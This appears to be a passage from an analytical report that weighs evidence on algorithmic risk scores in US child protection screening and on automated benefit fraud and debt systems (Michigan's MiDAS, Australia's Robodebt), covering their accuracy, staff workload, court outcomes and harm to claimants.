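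Ujué Agudo, who studies how AI affects human decisions, suggests that people record their own decision before they see the software's. This would separate accuracy from deference fairly well. If officers usually chose the same level independently, and those levels predicted later violence, the 95% would reflect accurate assessments by both officers and software. If they often chose a higher level but lowered it after seeing the score, they would be deferring. To check whether officers lack time, the ministry could compare busy and quiet shifts at the same station. Rushed officers would probably change fewer levels, consult fewer witnesses and mark more answers as "not known". The ministry could also test whether the women whose levels officers raised were in more danger than others with the same original score, although the extra protection would hide some of the difference.

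## Child protection hotlines: the same number of investigations, better aimed

Spanish police cannot test VioGén by leaving some women unprotected. A child protection agency in Colorado avoided that problem by withholding only the risk score. Its social workers reviewed reports of abuse and neglect as usual, and whether they also saw a computer's prediction was random. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) followed 4,681 of the children through hospital records. Most of the police and court tools in the earlier sections lack this kind of evidence, and much of what the trial found is encouraging.

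American child protection agencies receive about four million reports a year, concerning a tenth of the country's children, and they cannot visit every family. If they wrongly decide not to investigate, a child may suffer more abuse. But an investigation can be frightening and intrusive, and about 37% of American children go through at least one before they grow up.

### From a call to a visit

In the trial county, three-quarters of reports come from people who are legally required to report, such as teachers, police officers and doctors. A hotline worker writes down the allegation, and a team of about five social workers usually discusses it the next weekday morning. One of them looks up the family's records while another types notes. The team sends an investigator in about 30% of cases, compared with about half nationally. Most of the other families hear nothing, and many never learn that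 anyone reported them.

The score runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The chance of removal is below 0.5% at a score of 1, 14% at 15 and 48% at 20. The Centre for Social Data Analytics in New Zealand fitted the model to about 500,000 older records. Most of the model's predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection, and it doesn't use the new allegation, so a child with no history could get a low score on the day a doctor reports a suspicious fracture.

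The score is advisory. It summarises records the team could already look up, so it did not remove any step from the review. Someone also had to open the tool, read out the scores and note them down, which added a small step.

### What happened to the children

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. When a household was first reported, the software randomly assigned it to the group with a score or the group without one, and it stayed in that group if it was reported again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it.

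The teams investigated about 30% of children in both groups. But from 30 days after the first report, the children whose scores the teams could see did better on all six hospital measures.

| Hospital records after the report | Without the score | Change with the score | Chance of a gap this large if the score had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent visits per child | 0.54 | −13% | 11% |
| Visits with an injury | 0.17 | −21% | 7% |
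| Avoidable emergency visits | 0.14 | −12% | 34% |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol | 0.08 | −44% | 6% |
| Visits for assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 14% |
| Visits with confirmed maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 59% |
| Children in the worst 1% for overall harm | 1.5% | −60% | 0.4% |

Injury visits fell by about three per 100 children. None of the six measures is statistically significant at the 5% level on its own, but together they are. Grimon and Mills averaged them into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on this index than the others, a gap about nine times the size of the drop.

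The benefit is more likely than not to be real, but its size is uncertain. Grimon and Mills registered the six measures in advance, but not how they would combine them or the test of the worst 1%. Several other ways of combining the measures gave similar results, though the evidence was weaker for the simplest, a count of separate visits. That count fell by 13%, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in ten. A programming error also overwrote the group assignments of some families, and the researchers had to drop 238 children.

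The findings on race are weaker, because only 170 of the children were Black. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. The gap is 60 percentage points in the paper's text but 43 in its regression. With the score, the gap almost disappeared, and harm among these Black children did not detectably rise. The estimate shrinks by nearly half and is no longer statistically significant when the researchers use hospital records to help identify Black children, or use the full 20-point score as they had originally planned. Gaps in harm also narrowed for Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families, but chance could explain those changes.

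### Why high scores did not bring more visits

The chance of an investigation hardly depended on the risk score in either group, even though children with high scores went on to suffer more harm. The score therefore did not protect children in the obvious way, by directing investigators to those with the highest scores.

The teams had good reasons not to follow the score. The law requires them to investigate some allegations whatever the family's history, and forbids them to investigate others that would not count as abuse or neglect even if true. The agency had also investigated 30% of the children with the top score within the past year, so another visit might have achieved little. The score predicts how much danger a child is in, but the team has to decide whether a visit would reduce that danger.

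The teams nevertheless chose better when they had the score. Grimon and Mills compared the children whom teams with and without the score decided not to investigate. Random assignment should have put the two groups at equal risk at the start, so if the uninvestigated children in one group later came to less harm, its teams must have been better at recognising who was safe. Harm among these children was 0.06 standard deviations lower when teams had the score, though the difference was only weakly significant. A second test supports this. Investigators, who did not normally see the score, recorded an earlier injury in about 11% of the children they visited when teams had the score, compared with 6% when teams did not.

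The teams' notes may help explain this. With the score, teams more often mentioned siblings or custody (63% of cases instead of 59%) and more often used words about time, such as "prior" or "new" (69% instead of 65%). Nearly all of the benefit came in difficult cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that with the family's past summarized in a single number, teams could focus more on the new allegation and on what had changed at home. They cannot rule out that any reminder of the family's history would have worked as well.

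Discretion had weakened Kentucky's advisory bail score, but it seems to have helped in Colorado. One likely reason is that the Colorado workers knew exactly what the score left out and had that information in front of them. They also had to reach a unanimous decision, whereas a Kentucky judge decided alone during a short phone call.

### Could the score have decided alone?

State law did not allow a third group in which the score alone determined who was investigated, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. Their rule was to investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores. When the rule and the team led to the same decision, they took the outcome from hospital records. For children whom only the team had chosen to investigate, the researchers assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the rule. For children whom only the rule would have selected, the researchers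 tried a range of values for how much a visit helps.

Even with that advantage, the rule did slightly worse than workers who could see the score, unless visits helped far more than seems realistic. The difference was within the margin of error. According to the paper's summary, people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but that claim is stronger than this evidence on children's health supports. The evidence on who gets investigated is clearer. The rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did without the score, with no sign of a larger health benefit for them.

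A second simulation tested whether the agency should at least make visits compulsory at the highest scores. Children who scored 20 but received no visit later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average when workers did not have the tool, and 0.1 above it when they did. A compulsory visit might therefore have helped many children in the first group but few in the second, because workers who saw the score had already picked out most of those in danger. The test involved few children, and its result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

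A simulation like the one Kleinberg and colleagues ran for bail would have missed the main benefit in Colorado, which came from decisions that neither the workers nor the score would have produced alone.

### Pittsburgh's default

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, went further than Colorado and set a default decision for the highest scores. Its Allegheny Family Screening Tool, in use since August 2016, was the first automated model to help child protection staff choose which reports to investigate. It draws on more data than the Colorado tool, including court, jail and birth records. State law requires staff to investigate every abuse allegation, so the tool affects only reports of neglect and similar concerns, which make up most of the total.

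Before 2016, screeners could search the same records, but they had little guidance on how to use them, and managers could not tell whether they had looked. Now screeners run the tool after reading the report. If the score is above 17 and a child in the case is 16 or younger, the screen shows "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number. The case then goes to an investigator unless a supervisor agrees to close it. For low scores in families without young children, the tool recommends closing the case, but screeners can still have it investigated without asking anyone.

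*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers almost 80,000 of these reports from 2010 to 2019. Half of them involved a Black child, so the study provides much more evidence about race than the Colorado trial. Before the tool was introduced, screeners were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. Afterward, the gap shrank by 3.3 points. Among similar reports with the same score, it fell from 6.4 points to about 3.3.

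The change was largest among high-scoring reports, where the default applied. Investigations of these reports increased, and they increased more for white children, which closed about two-thirds of the racial gap in investigation rates. That reduction lasted, but across all reports the gap narrowed sharply at first and then partly returned. The effect of risk scores also faded in Kentucky, where judges remained free to ignore them.

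The gap in removals from home also fell by about half, although the most careful version of that estimate is only weakly significant. The error rates suggest that screeners had not begun to miss more Black children in danger, which could also have narrowed the gap.

| Out of every 1,000 neglect reports | White children, before | White children, after | Black children, before | Black children, after |
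|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without a visit, child removed within six months | 15 | 12 | 30 | 27 |
| Investigated, no allegation confirmed | 217 | 178 | 248 | 202 |

These are comparisons over time, so something other than the tool may explain the changes. Confirmation rates did not improve for abuse reports, which the tool did not affect, so a county-wide trend is an unlikely explanation. Removal is an imperfect measure of danger, because the same agency helps decide which children are removed.

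Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein run the research programme behind these models, and Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool. Their involvement is a reason to want outside replication, but the large sample and the comparison with abuse reports make the Allegheny results hard to dismiss.

### Scores in the morning but not in the afternoon

Because of a limitation in the case management system, teams in another large western county could see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, used this difference to estimate the score's effects after its launch in December 2021. They report that the total number of investigations did not change, but teams investigated fewer low-risk children and sent more low-risk cases to an informal assessment instead. The effects faded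 over time, even though teams consulted the tool more often.

The study is less convincing than its design suggests. Timestamps from before the launch were too poor to separate morning from afternoon meetings, so nobody knows how much the two already differed. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, the opposite of what we would expect if the score mainly reduced investigations. The types of report also differed between the sessions. The paper is inconsistent too, attributing the overall effect to more investigations of low-risk children in one passage but reporting fewer in the summary. Its finding that the total number of investigations stayed about the same fits the Colorado trial, but its more detailed results deserve little weight.

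### Listening to the meetings

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of 41 recorded team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, held soon after the county introduced a similar score. The meetings covered 207 reports.

Workers liked scores that agreed with them and ignored scores in the middle of the range. One called a 12 "a very neutral number". Some made a game of guessing the score before they opened the tool. When the score contradicted their view, they usually explained the difference away, arguing for instance that the tool gave too much weight to old allegations or could not account for a parent having just stopped taking medication. These were often fair points about a model that cannot use the contents of the current report. Across all the transcripts, a high score changed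 only two decisions. In one, a team that had planned to close a report of sexual abuse saw a score of 20 and asked colleagues already working with the family to look into it.

Timing may explain why this result differs from the trial's, in which the score improved decisions. The Colorado trial teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could shape the conversation. The Douglas County teams were told to reach a view first and check the score afterwards, when it could only confirm or challenge that view. Having people decide first is a common suggestion for preventing automation bias, and Ujué Agudo proposed it for Spain's police. If the order does explain the difference, this safeguard may also remove much of the score's benefit, but nobody has tested the two orders against each other.

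Eiermann and colleagues also found no statistical link between scores and decisions, which they take as confirmation that the tool rarely changed anyone's mind. That evidence is not enough, because teams in the trial chose better with the tool than without it even though their decisions hardly tracked the scores either. The transcripts are still good evidence that the workers Eiermann and colleagues studied did not defer to the software, although those workers knew that researchers were recording them.

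### Fewer confirmed allegations nationwide

*Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national child protection records from 2010 to 2023, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. It uses difference-in-differences to estimate the effects of counties adopting predictive screening. The number of investigations did not rise. The share in which investigators confirmed ("substantiated") an allegation fell by about 15%, with similar falls for white and non-white children. The average investigation took 7.4 days longer (about 14%).

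The paper attributes this to "routinized deference", in which workers under time pressure accept the tool's recommendation by habit. In this explanation, they spend less effort analysing cases and more verifying the output and dealing with exceptions. If so, the tool moved work from analysis to checking and made the results worse.

The studies that observed workers directly give this explanation little support. The Colorado teams did not investigate high scorers more often, and the Douglas County teams disputed the score. In Pittsburgh, a technical fault once caused the tool to display some incorrect scores, and Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research showing that screeners followed the tool less often in those cases. Pittsburgh's default provides the clearest sign of compliance, but there the share of investigations that confirmed an allegation rose.

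The mechanism also has a gap, because investigators decide whether a report is substantiated, and in both Colorado and Pittsburgh they do not normally see the score. Screeners who defer to the score could still lower the substantiation rate by sending investigators the wrong families. A model that relies on history might give high scores to families with long records but weak new allegations. The paper finds the fall only among reports from professionals, which usually yield the most confirmed cases, and describes this as a sign of such misclassification. That would be a failure of targeting, but it would not prove that anyone had stopped using their own judgement.

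Changes in procedure could produce the same figures. In Colorado, only the stricter of two tracks requires a formal finding. For example, an agency might confirm allegations in 20 of every 100 cases, then move some milder cases to the other track, including three that it would have confirmed. If its records still count all 100 cases, the confirmation rate falls from 20% to 17%, a relative drop of 15%, even though the agency is visiting the same families. Counties that buy a predictive tool may well reform their procedures around the same time, and researchers comparing counties cannot easily separate the effect of the tool from the effect of the reforms.

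The national study has the advantage of covering ordinary use over many years. The Colorado trial lasted only 17 months, and its teams were trained, encouraged by managers and able to argue over cases with colleagues. Workers who screen calls alone in an understaffed office may defer to the tool much more. Hospital records from more counties would test this better than substantiation rates. If workers had stopped analysing cases, more of the children they left at home should later arrive in hospital with injuries, but in Colorado those children came to less harm.

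### Minutes, days and hours

None of the five studies measured total staff time, and only the trial compared the length of a task with and without the score.

| Study | Time measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | Length of team discussions | About 20 minutes, no significant change |
| Eiermann and colleagues | Minutes on each stage of a review | 12 minutes in total, with no comparison between cases with and without a score |
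| *Routinized Deference* | Length of investigations in days | 7.4 days longer |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | None | |
| Haim and Vaithianathan | None | |

In the trial, discussions with the score were about one minute shorter, but the margin of error runs from almost three minutes shorter to nearly one minute longer. Grimon and Mills also cite a separate experiment by Fitzpatrick and others that found a small reduction in discussion time. In Douglas County's recordings, teams spent about three minutes on the family's past, four and a half on the new report and three on deliberation. This may explain why the saving is small, since the score can shorten the first part only if workers stop reading the records themselves.

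Even if each discussion really were one minute shorter, with five people in the room that would free only about eight staff hours per 100 reports. The 30 investigations that follow from those reports would take 300 hours if each takes ten hours. Avoiding one investigation would save more time than shortening all 100 discussions, but the number of investigations did not fall.

Better targeting therefore doesn't necessarily reduce work, and can even add to it. An investigator who finds nothing can close the case, while one who finds an injured child may have to arrange medical care, services or a court hearing. Based on the trial's figures, investigators would find earlier injuries in about three of those 30 children instead of two. If the additional child needed 20 more hours of work, that would cancel the time saved in the meetings. The trial detected no overall rise in services, so this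 extra work may not have occurred, but nobody counted the hours.

The longer investigations in the national study are just as hard to interpret. As in New Jersey, keeping cases open longer raises the caseload, here by about 14%, but it may not add work, because a file can sit untouched for a week. The extra days could reflect more careful work, harder cases or a staff shortage. Whatever the reason, the family waits another week to learn the outcome.

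Fixed meeting times can also keep faster discussions from reducing staff hours. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a team had one hour for up to four reports, and on busy days a supervisor alone decided any that were left over. Faster discussions there would let the whole team consider more of the reports.

The strongest financial argument for the Colorado tool also rests on harm avoided. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills estimate that about 20 fewer children suffered extreme harm, and they put the public cost of maltreatment at $62,500 per child, which gives a saving of $1.25 million. This assumes that the score spared each of those children any maltreatment, although many had probably suffered it already. Even a quarter of the estimated saving would cover the initial cost. Schools, hospitals and courts would save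 most of the money, over many years, while the child protection agency would have as many reports to discuss as before.

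## Michigan and Australia: automated fraud and debt notices that ended in court

Child protection teams in Colorado discussed every report, whether or not they saw a score. Benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia instead removed most of the initial review by staff. Their software compared income records and sent a notice to the person concerned when two records disagreed. The person then owed money unless they produced evidence to explain the difference. Michigan's system, MiDAS, made these decisions from October 2013 to August 2015. Australia's scheme, which became known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to November 2019. Both applied fixed rules rather than estimating how likely someone was to have cheated.

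### From a mismatch to a fraud finding

Under Michigan law, an overpayment counts as benefit fraud only if the claimant received it through an intentional and material false statement or omission. Software can detect an overpayment from the records, but not whether the claimant intended to mislead. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS went from detecting an overpayment to finding intent. A consultancy had recommended automation partly to change an "Agency culture where staff is reluctant to render a determination of fraud".

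MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave only a quarterly total, the software spread it evenly over the 13 weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks, lost the job and then claimed benefits would appear to have earned wages in every week of the claim. The agency decided that Khadija Cole had earned $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in 2014. It demanded $4,706 in overpaid benefits and a penalty of $18,824.

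When MiDAS flagged a case, it sent the claimant a questionnaire with two questions, one on whether they had intentionally given false information and the other on why they had felt entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, and three of them led to a finding of fraud even if the claimant had denied any intention to mislead. One was "I needed the money", and the others were that someone else had filed the claim and that someone else had reported for the claimant.

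Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic correspondence and 14 if they used the post. If they did not reply in time, the system recorded intentional fraud by default. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the fraud cases it reviewed had resulted from these defaults.

Many people never saw the questionnaire. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so it often sent the form to people who had long since stopped receiving benefits. It posted the form to their old online accounts and sent a generic email that did not mention fraud. Paper forms went to the last known address, and the agency kept using addresses after letters sent there had come back undelivered.

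The agency then issued two notices with the same title and form number, often with different case numbers. One explained the overpayment, and the other accused the claimant of intentional deception without explaining why the agency believed it. The claimant had 30 days to object. The penalty was twice the overpayment for amounts below $500 and four times for amounts of $500 or more, so a person who had received $1,000 too much owed $5,000, plus interest at 1% a month. If the claimant did not pay, MiDAS requested their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

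The agency has given conflicting figures for how often a person took part in these decisions. In the federal litigation, it estimated that about 14.8% of fraud findings were automatic. Its own review, described below, counted 64% of unappealed cases as resolved by computer. The figures probably use different definitions, since staff could handle some stages of a case and software others.

Staff were also sometimes barely involved. In December 2014 an employee typed in answers that the claimant Hyon Pak had written by hand two years earlier, and about four hours later the software closed his cases as fraud. An agency employee later swore that she had decided the cases.

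### Which cases were 93% wrong

The best-known figure about MiDAS, a 93% error rate, comes from a review the agency carried out in 2016, after it had stopped making automatic fraud findings. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that rate for the cases reviewed by then, out of 53,633 the system had flagged as fraud. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reported that staff had re-examined 22,427 cases and found no fraud in 20,965. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the cases reviewed in 2016 were those the computer had decided. The 93% therefore does not cover every fraud finding of the period.

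The agency then reviewed the rest. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports the final results for people who had never appealed.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| First batch, decided by computer (2016) | 22,427 | 93% |
| All cases decided by computer, including the first batch | 40,195 | 85% |
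| Cases that an investigator also handled | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. For decisions made by computer, the reversal rate fell from 93% in the first batch to 85% overall, because the agency reversed only about three-quarters of the rest. It reversed a much smaller share of the findings that involved an investigator, but those cases may have differed in other ways. For instance, more of the claimants may have replied.

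A reversal did not always mean that the claimant had been paid the right amount. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency says that most of these people had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. In other cases, the quarterly wages reported by the employer had been earned outside the weeks on benefits. Reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on a failure to reply, and a few of those claimants may have cheated. The 93% figure is therefore a reasonable measure of how many fraud penalties had no evidence behind them, though a poor estimate of how many people were owed all the benefits they received.

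Even at a precision as low as about 7%, a flag can be useful if a person can check it with little effort. MiDAS attached a fourfold penalty to the flag and left the checking to the claimant. The agency's staff eventually examined all 62,784 cases, up to four years late. At one hour per case, that would have occupied about 37 people for a year. The announcement gives the number of cases but not the hours spent on them, and it does not compare that work with any work MiDAS had saved.

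Other work reached the hearing system sooner. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of appeals waiting for a judge peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, a count that probably includes disputes unrelated to fraud. Judges upheld the agency in only 8% of fraud appeals and reversed, dismissed, changed or sent back the rest. Deb Fragel, who represented claimants, described hearings where the judge dismissed the case after everyone had prepared, travelled and taken time off work. These hours count as "challenges" in the workload accounting. Much of this work was failure demand, since a call to an employer at the start might have prevented it.

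The system also created routine work for agency staff. Government Technology reports that tasks left over from older claims made up 33% of the agency's work in 2014, partly because the data that staff had transferred to MiDAS were hard to use.

The fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public, and legislators took $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. MiDAS would have looked like a success if judged by the money it brought in.

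### Nine years to a settlement

According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910, and he objected in time. The hearing office sent the matter back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before it had looked at his evidence. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later the agency declared its findings void, and it then returned his money.

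A 2019 ruling limited his class action to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015 (Michigan Attorney General's *State of Michigan Announces Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action* (2022)). In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court decided that people could claim damages from the state for breaching its constitution. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024 (Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024)).

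Bridge Michigan reports that more than 3,000 people share the money, an average of at most about $6,700 each before any legal fees. Those recipients are a small fraction of the 49,910 people whose cases the agency had reviewed. By August 2017 the agency was also refunding $20.8 million to people after reversing its findings against them.

Two federal lawsuits had mixed results. Claimants filed the first in April 2015, four months before automatic findings ended, and it led to a 2017 settlement in which the agency agreed to review old cases. In the second, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan saw "strong evidence" that the procedures fell short of basic due process, the right to fair notice and a hearing. But it refused to let 67,740 claims proceed as one case, because some people had never received a notice, others had ignored theirs, and the role of staff varied from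 case to case.

An appeal court then gave two agency supervisors immunity in 2023 (*Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, FindLaw). The court reasoned that the four remaining claimants had received some notice and could have appealed at several levels before the state took any money, and that no earlier case had clearly forbidden this process. It did not decide whether the notices were lawful.

### Half a year's wages, spread over a whole year

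Robodebt used the same shortcut as Michigan, but over a longer period. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* (2026) describes the method. The Department of Human Services took a person's income from tax records, divided it evenly across the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. If the two differed, the person had to supply information explaining the gap, or the department raised a debt. It could then recover the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

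Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, so the averages were right only for people with steady pay. Suppose that someone earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then loses the job and receives benefits for the second half, with no earnings at all. The calculation is

A$13,000 / 26 fortnights = A$500 a fortnight

The person truthfully reported no income in 13 fortnights, but now seems to have hidden A$500 in each.

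A hypothetical benefit lets recipients earn A$150 a fortnight, then falls by 50 cents for every further dollar. An income of A$500 a fortnight would reduce it by A$175, so the system would issue a debt notice for 13 fortnights × A$175 = A$2,275. The next table adds a second person, who also earned A$13,000 but earned it while receiving benefits and reported none of it.

| | Worked first, then claimed | Worked secretly while claiming |
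|---|---|---|
| Income in the tax record | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
| True income per fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$5,525 |
| Debt from averaging | A$2,275 | A$2,275 |

Averaging annual income produces a false debt for an honest person and misses more than half of what a dishonest person owes. Adjusting a threshold could not fix this, because an annual total does not show when someone earned the money.

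People with irregular work were the most exposed to errors from income averaging. Professor Whiteford, who examined averaging for the later public inquiry, points out in a summary published by Austaxpolicy that students were especially likely to have the wrong income because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. He told ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* that when he warned about the method in 2017, he thought, "they can't possibly have done that".

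### What the government knew

Before the scheme began, lawyers in the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, which required actual fortnightly income, according to the inquiry's report, which the Federal Court of Australia quotes at length. The report says that in February 2015 officials told ministers that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

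From July 2015, Australia's federal government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard disputes over benefits, rejected income averaging as the basis for a debt in many cases, but the government kept using it against everyone else. The inquiry concluded that it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, but the scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that.

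The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts from averaged income alone. Claimants filed a class action the same month. In 2020 the government settled it and cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, as the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records in its summary. The commission began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

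### A saving of A$1.7 billion that became a cost

The Royal Commission had access to documents that the claimants had not seen when they settled. The documents suggested that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or did not care whether it was. In September 2024 two claimants sought to reopen the case. A year later the Commonwealth agreed to a second settlement, which the Federal Court of Australia approved on 23 June 2026.

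The table compares the promised saving with what followed. Most figures come from the court's judgment. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) gives the inquiry's budget, and Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives the cost to government agencies.

| | A$ million |
|---|---|
| Saving promised in 2015, over five years | 1,700 |
| Costs of government agencies | 971 |
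| First settlement | 112 |
| Second settlement, at most | 548.5 |
| Royal Commission, as budgeted | 30 |
| Total of these four costs | about 1,660 |
| Money recovered unlawfully and refunded | 751 |

Excluding refunds, which only returned other people's money, the costs almost exactly equal the savings the government had hoped for. With refunds, the total is about A$2.41 billion, which matches the figure of more than A$2.4 billion in The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

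The comparison is not exact. The A$1.7 billion was for a package of measures, although most of it was to come from Robodebt. The scheme also recovered some genuine overpayments, but Money magazine reports that nobody knows whether these came close to the cost of collecting them. All these figures are in dollars, so they do not show how many hours of staff checking the scheme avoided or later created.

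More than half of the people paid under the first settlement got less than A$300, according to Money magazine, and a quarter got less than A$50. The Conversation describes these payments as interest on the refunds.

The second settlement provides A$475 million in compensation, of which A$35 million goes to the company that funded the litigation. For about 125,000 registered claimants, that leaves an average of around A$3,500. Those who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without evidence. Others must show a loss to receive A$1,000. Anyone with a larger loss can ask for an individual assessment and may receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness.

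These assessments are the individual checks that the scheme originally avoided. The law firm that runs them expects administration to cost A$56.9 million, or about A$455 per registered claimant, and expects to finish paying claimants in July 2028. The first payments should go out before the end of 2026, according to the Australian Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*.

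### What the notices did to people

Katherine Prygodicz, who led the Australian class action, twice faced demands for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to Garbutt-Young in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Some people went without food to pay. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Federal Court of Australia found many documented deaths connected to the debts. The second settlement therefore also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died in connection with a debt.

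In Michigan, three of the five people who brought the second federal case had filed for bankruptcy. The state took $5,983.71 from Kristen Mendyk's wages and tax refund. When it reconsidered her case in 2016, it mailed the result to an old address. She and Khadija Cole later signed agreements admitting fraud while their bankruptcies were in progress. They may have been guilty or may have wanted to end the dispute.

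Northern Express describes a claimant named Martin, who worked part-time while on benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she halved each payment and reported that as her weekly income. The employer had reported her actual earnings for each week, and MiDAS treated the difference as fraud. She won after a year and a half, and did not learn what she was accused of until near the end.

### Why few appeals do not show few errors

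An agency cannot assume its claims are correct because people don't appeal them or because they pay. In Michigan, people appealed and resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7% of the total, so counting only successful appeals would have put the error rate at 7% at most. When the agency then reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed 70% of them. In Australia, 88% of the people with unlawful debts paid something or had money taken from them.

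To appeal, a person must learn of the decision in time, realise that it is wrong, know how to challenge it, and have the records and time to do so. If half of the remaining people drop out at each of these four steps, only about 6% appeal, even when every decision is wrong.

Both systems made their notices harder to challenge. Michigan's notices did not mention that people could appeal late if they had a good reason. Teddy Broe, another claimant in the Bauserman case, had stopped checking his online account once his benefits ended, and the agency at first rejected his appeal as late. The long search periods also made records harder to obtain. Australia looked for overpayments back to the 2010–11 financial year, and someone who had worked casually for a firm that later closed might have no way to get old payslips.

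Some failures to respond were not the agency's fault. Someone had opened Patti Jo Cahoo's account 22 times between the questionnaire and the fraud finding, and she admitted to regularly deleting the agency's emails. But ignoring a letter is not fraud, and the agency could have asked the employer for weekly wages instead.

Normally an authority that accuses someone has to prove the accusation. When the person screened has to disprove it instead, the work moves to them too. If each of the 433,000 Australians with an unlawful debt had spent five hours looking for payslips, telephoning and filling in forms, they would have worked about 2.2 million hours in total, as much as nearly 1,300 full-time employees work in a year. Those who gave up spent fewer hours and spared the tribunal the work of hearing them, so the system appeared to save the most work where people were least able to defend themselves.

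When a tribunal ruled against averaging, it cancelled one person's debt, but the agency kept using the rule. Appeals correct a faulty rule only if someone in the agency reads the rulings and has the authority to change the rule. A random check, like Kent's full investigation of cases its tool would have closed, does not depend on who complains. If Michigan's staff had reviewed even 200 randomly chosen findings in the first month, they would very probably have discovered that most were unsound.

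### A trial in Peru that counted appeals

Appeals are more informative when the people affected can easily make them. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, studied an algorithm at Peru's environmental enforcement agency that assigned legal analysts to cases against firms accused of breaking environmental rules. An analyst still wrote up each case, and the firm could respond before the agency imposed a penalty.

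In the second half of 2023, the agency randomly divided 95 analysts with 1,405 cases into two groups. The algorithm produced a list of cases for each analyst. Officials then erased the lists for one group and asked managers to distribute those cases as they saw fit, so both groups' cases came from the same pool.

By the end of the year, analysts had finished 44% of the cases that managers assigned and 38% of those that the algorithm assigned. After adjustment for differences between analysts and cases, the gap was 5 percentage points. It was significant only at the 10% level, and only with those adjustments, so the evidence of a slowdown is modest.

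This is probably because managers knew their staff. They gave complex cases to experienced analysts, whereas the algorithm mostly spread them evenly, and the loss was concentrated in complex cases. A simpler intervention, showing analysts a suggested completion date, raised on-time completion by about 4 points, mainly where managers had assigned the work. Managers in the trial had fewer analysts to consider than usual, which may have improved their choices.

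Firms appealed in about 31% of cases, and the algorithm made no detectable difference to that rate. The margin of error is almost 6 percentage points either way, so a moderate change could have gone unnoticed. The algorithm may also have affected which cases got far enough to be appealed. Ferreira and Cermeño León therefore treat the result only as evidence against a large drop in quality.

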